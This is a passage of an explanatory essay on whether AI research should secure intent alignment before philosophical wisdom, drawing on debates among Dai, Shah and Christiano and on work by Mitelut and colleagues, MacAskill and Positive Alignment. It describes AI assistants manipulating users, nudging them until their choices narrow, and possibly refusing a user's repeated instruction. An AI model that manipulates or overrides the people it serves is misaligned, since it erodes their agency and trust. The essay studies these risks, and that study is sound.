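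Dai asked whether motive or competence had failed. Shah at first called it a failure of competence, because the imitation never wanted the catastrophe. Dai pointed out that the combined system was no longer trying to do what the user wanted. Shah then accepted that the combined system wasn't aligned, though he doubted it had a single motive. Christiano answered that it isn't aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions.

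If Christiano is right, researchers have to recheck the whole system's motives whenever they make it more capable, including when they add something meant to make it better at moral questions. Shah agreed that the lack of a clean division between motive and skill was a drawback. He still hoped to solve the problem of motive first, because he believed this would remove most of the danger.

### Whether either can safely come first

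Christiano's reason for beginning with alignment comes from concern for wisdom. He regards intent alignment as a step toward separating deliberation from competition. Today, people who want to think slowly about what matters may lose out to those making money or fighting wars. If Alice and Bob each had an aligned AI to compete on their behalf and keep them safe, they could take as long as they liked to work out what they want, then direct their AIs to act on their conclusions. If the AIs were misaligned, the future might instead reflect whatever goals are easiest to give a machine.

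Shah defended putting alignment first with an analogy. A fair coin will be flipped 21 times, and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often. You can easily build a machine that misreports 1% of flips, or you can try to build a perfect one, with a 50% chance of finishing in time. The easy machine would give the right answer about 97% of the time. Trying for the perfect one, and guessing if you fail, would succeed 75% of the time. The easy machine stands for work on motive, and the perfect one for attempts at a stronger guarantee of safety. The analogy supports Shah only if the errors that remain after solving motive are small and scattered, like the misreported flips. If a single persuasive argument could mislead millions of users in the same direction, the errors would be large and correlated.

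A philosopher who had moved into AI safety made a more practical case for waiting. Philosophical problems are so hard that Derek Parfit spent decades on a book about ethics and persuaded few of his colleagues. An obedient AI with no philosophical agenda of its own could lay out every position on a question, the objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Philosophers would then not have to spend their lives working out one small part of a debate.

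Dai answered that the map grows exponentially with each round of replies, and nobody knows how much of it people need to see. Philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree, so someone has to judge which arguments to pursue and what to conclude. If AI is also speeding up technology and creating urgent new questions, people will be tempted to let it draw the conclusions for them. Dai therefore thought it enormously risky to go through the transition to advanced AI with obedient assistants that couldn't reach correct philosophical conclusions on their own.

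The risks of starting with wisdom depend on the method. A booklet that helps patients compare treatments does no harm to alignment research, and better judgment among AI developers might improve it. Training an AI to be exceptionally good at moral argument before anyone can verify its motives is riskier, because the same skill could make it exceptionally good at manipulation. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that the two aims might also conflict over whether the AI should accept correction from less competent people.

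Different people can still do the two kinds of research. Christiano said he had a strong comparative advantage in intent alignment because he had built up intuitions that would be hard to pass on, and he supported others working on human judgment. Dai thought that AI researchers nevertheless had a moral responsibility for problems their technology makes worse. A technology that made people smarter would probably speed up moral and technical progress about equally, but AI might speed up technical progress much more. Shah thought this gave only a weak reason to look for the solution outside AI, since progress of any kind can create such problems.

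Alignment and wisdom researchers can reasonably specialize as long as someone is responsible for the part both fields need, which includes at least knowing when an AI's influence on a person is acceptable. If a team builds a well-motivated assistant and expects another team to define manipulation ten years later, it can't tell the assistant what counts as manipulation in the meantime. Dai has complained that alignment teams at AI companies have almost no professional philosophers to consult, comparing this to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. A philosopher replied that at least a few were working on alignment at Anthropic.

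### What helping one willing user leaves out

Building an assistant that is excellent at helping a willing user reflect would still leave part of wisdom research undone. Suppose the user's manager also has an assistant and wants to persuade the user to stay without a raise. Each assistant can be perfectly aligned with the person it serves. The user's assistant helps the user think about whether to leave, while the manager's assistant looks for the message most likely to change the user's mind.

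Dai expected the manager's assistant to have the easier task, because it can measure its success by whether the user stays and learn from each attempt. The user's assistant has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, a difference nobody knows how to define precisely. It could block all the manager's messages, but one of them might contain a good reason to stay.

Christiano acknowledged a limit on his plan to separate deliberation from competition. People need to hear one another's arguments to deliberate well, but the same conversations let them manipulate each other. He didn't think intent alignment solved the problem, and wasn't sure there was a clean answer. Rivals might agree to avoid certain kinds of persuasion, or deliberate apart for a long time before meeting again. But if one rival's AI wins the competition while they are still talking, that rival has less reason to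 compromise. Christiano also worried that without competition, people with badly mistaken beliefs might never have to face the consequences.

An aligned assistant may also neglect people its user doesn't care about, who might include the trainees. Even if every assistant helped its own user think clearly, a society could still make poor collective decisions. For example, each user might reasonably leave a shared problem to the others.

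An assistant might also gradually leave its user with fewer real choices. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, define agency in terms of the valuable goals a person will be able to choose and achieve in the future. They argue that an AI which only tries to satisfy people's intentions will tend to simplify those intentions, because simpler people are easier to satisfy. People may not object, since they can still feel in control after losing it.

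Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally good on average. When the value of each option to the person drifted at random, the person still used all four over 10,000 steps. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it believed the person valued most and slightly raised that option's value each time. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influence, but the person ended up choosing a single option almost exclusively. The effect was weaker when the AI knew only the person's starting values.

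The simulation shows how a small, steady push can outweigh much larger random ones, which tend to cancel out. It doesn't show that real assistants push like this, because the researchers built the push into the model. The simulated AI also pursues what it expects the person to value or approve of at the time. An assistant serving an idealized want, by contrast, would have a reason to stop pushing if the person, once informed, would mind losing the other options.

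Mitelut and colleagues anticipated the reply that intent alignment already includes protecting agency. They insist on a separate objective because people judge their own agency unreliably, and an AI trained on their judgments would learn to ignore losses that they don't notice. Their proposed AI chooses the action that maximizes the sum of two terms:

*expected human evaluation of the action + value of the goals that people will still have*

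The second term includes everyone the action affects. If the action makes a goal less valuable, the term also multiplies that goal's new value by a penalty factor, ζ (zeta). Suppose a user could either rise in their company or start a business, and each goal is worth 5. Without the penalty, an action that changes these values to 9 and 2 would increase the total from 10 to 11. If ζ is 0, the second goal adds nothing and the total falls to 9, so the AI should not take the action.

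This objective would protect outsiders and users who don't notice what they are losing. But it could also obstruct ordinary decisions, since committing to a career, a marriage or a city makes some other goals harder to achieve. If a user had thought carefully and wanted to give up the idea of a business, the AI would count that as damage. Mitelut and colleagues also concede that nobody could compute the effects of each action on everyone's future, and suggest checking actions against basic human rights instead.

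### Training help with reflection as an extra aim

Under other proposals, developers would train AI to improve people's thinking or lives as well as serve their wants. In his interview with Wiblin, Will MacAskill described a spectrum from a hammer, which does whatever its owner wants, to an AI with entirely its own goals. He wanted AI somewhere in between, with some broadly shared prosocial drives. He thought this was important because people will hand over more and more decisions to AI, and a few companies are now deciding how it will use its discretion.

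Some of the nudges MacAskill favored would benefit users in ways they would recognize if they could reflect, so an assistant that serves idealized wants may already have a reason to offer them. Others would clearly benefit society in ways the user doesn't care much about, and offering those requires an aim beyond intent alignment. Wiblin objected that many people would find it disturbing if an AI weighed their request against an agenda of making them better people. They might accept this from an AI trained on values they share, but not from one trained by people with very different commitments.

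*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, tries to answer this objection by relying on users' consent. It treats intent alignment as necessary for anything more ambitious and lets users decide how much more they want. Some could choose an AI that only follows instructions, while others could authorize one to help bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals. If a user has given that permission, an assistant that prompts them to reflect is doing what they want, so aiming for more than intent alignment adds little in their case. That aim would matter more for people who have never considered the choice, because a developer has to set the default for them.

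The paper also suggests that aiming at human flourishing could make AI safer by steering models away from faults such as flattery before those faults cause harm. It bases this partly on psychological findings that building people's strengths can reduce psychiatric symptoms. These findings are a reason to test the idea on AI models, but models may respond to training very differently from people.

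The proposals would differ on what to do if a user has heard about the bonus, declined to talk and repeated the instruction to send the letter. An intent-aligned assistant would normally send it. One with MacAskill's prosocial drives might first mention the colleagues who will have to meet Friday's deadline alone. One built on the formula from Mitelut and colleagues might refuse if it judged that too many of the user's future goals would suffer. Under *Positive Alignment*, the answer would depend on what the user had authorized, so the assistant would obey a user who had asked only for obedience.
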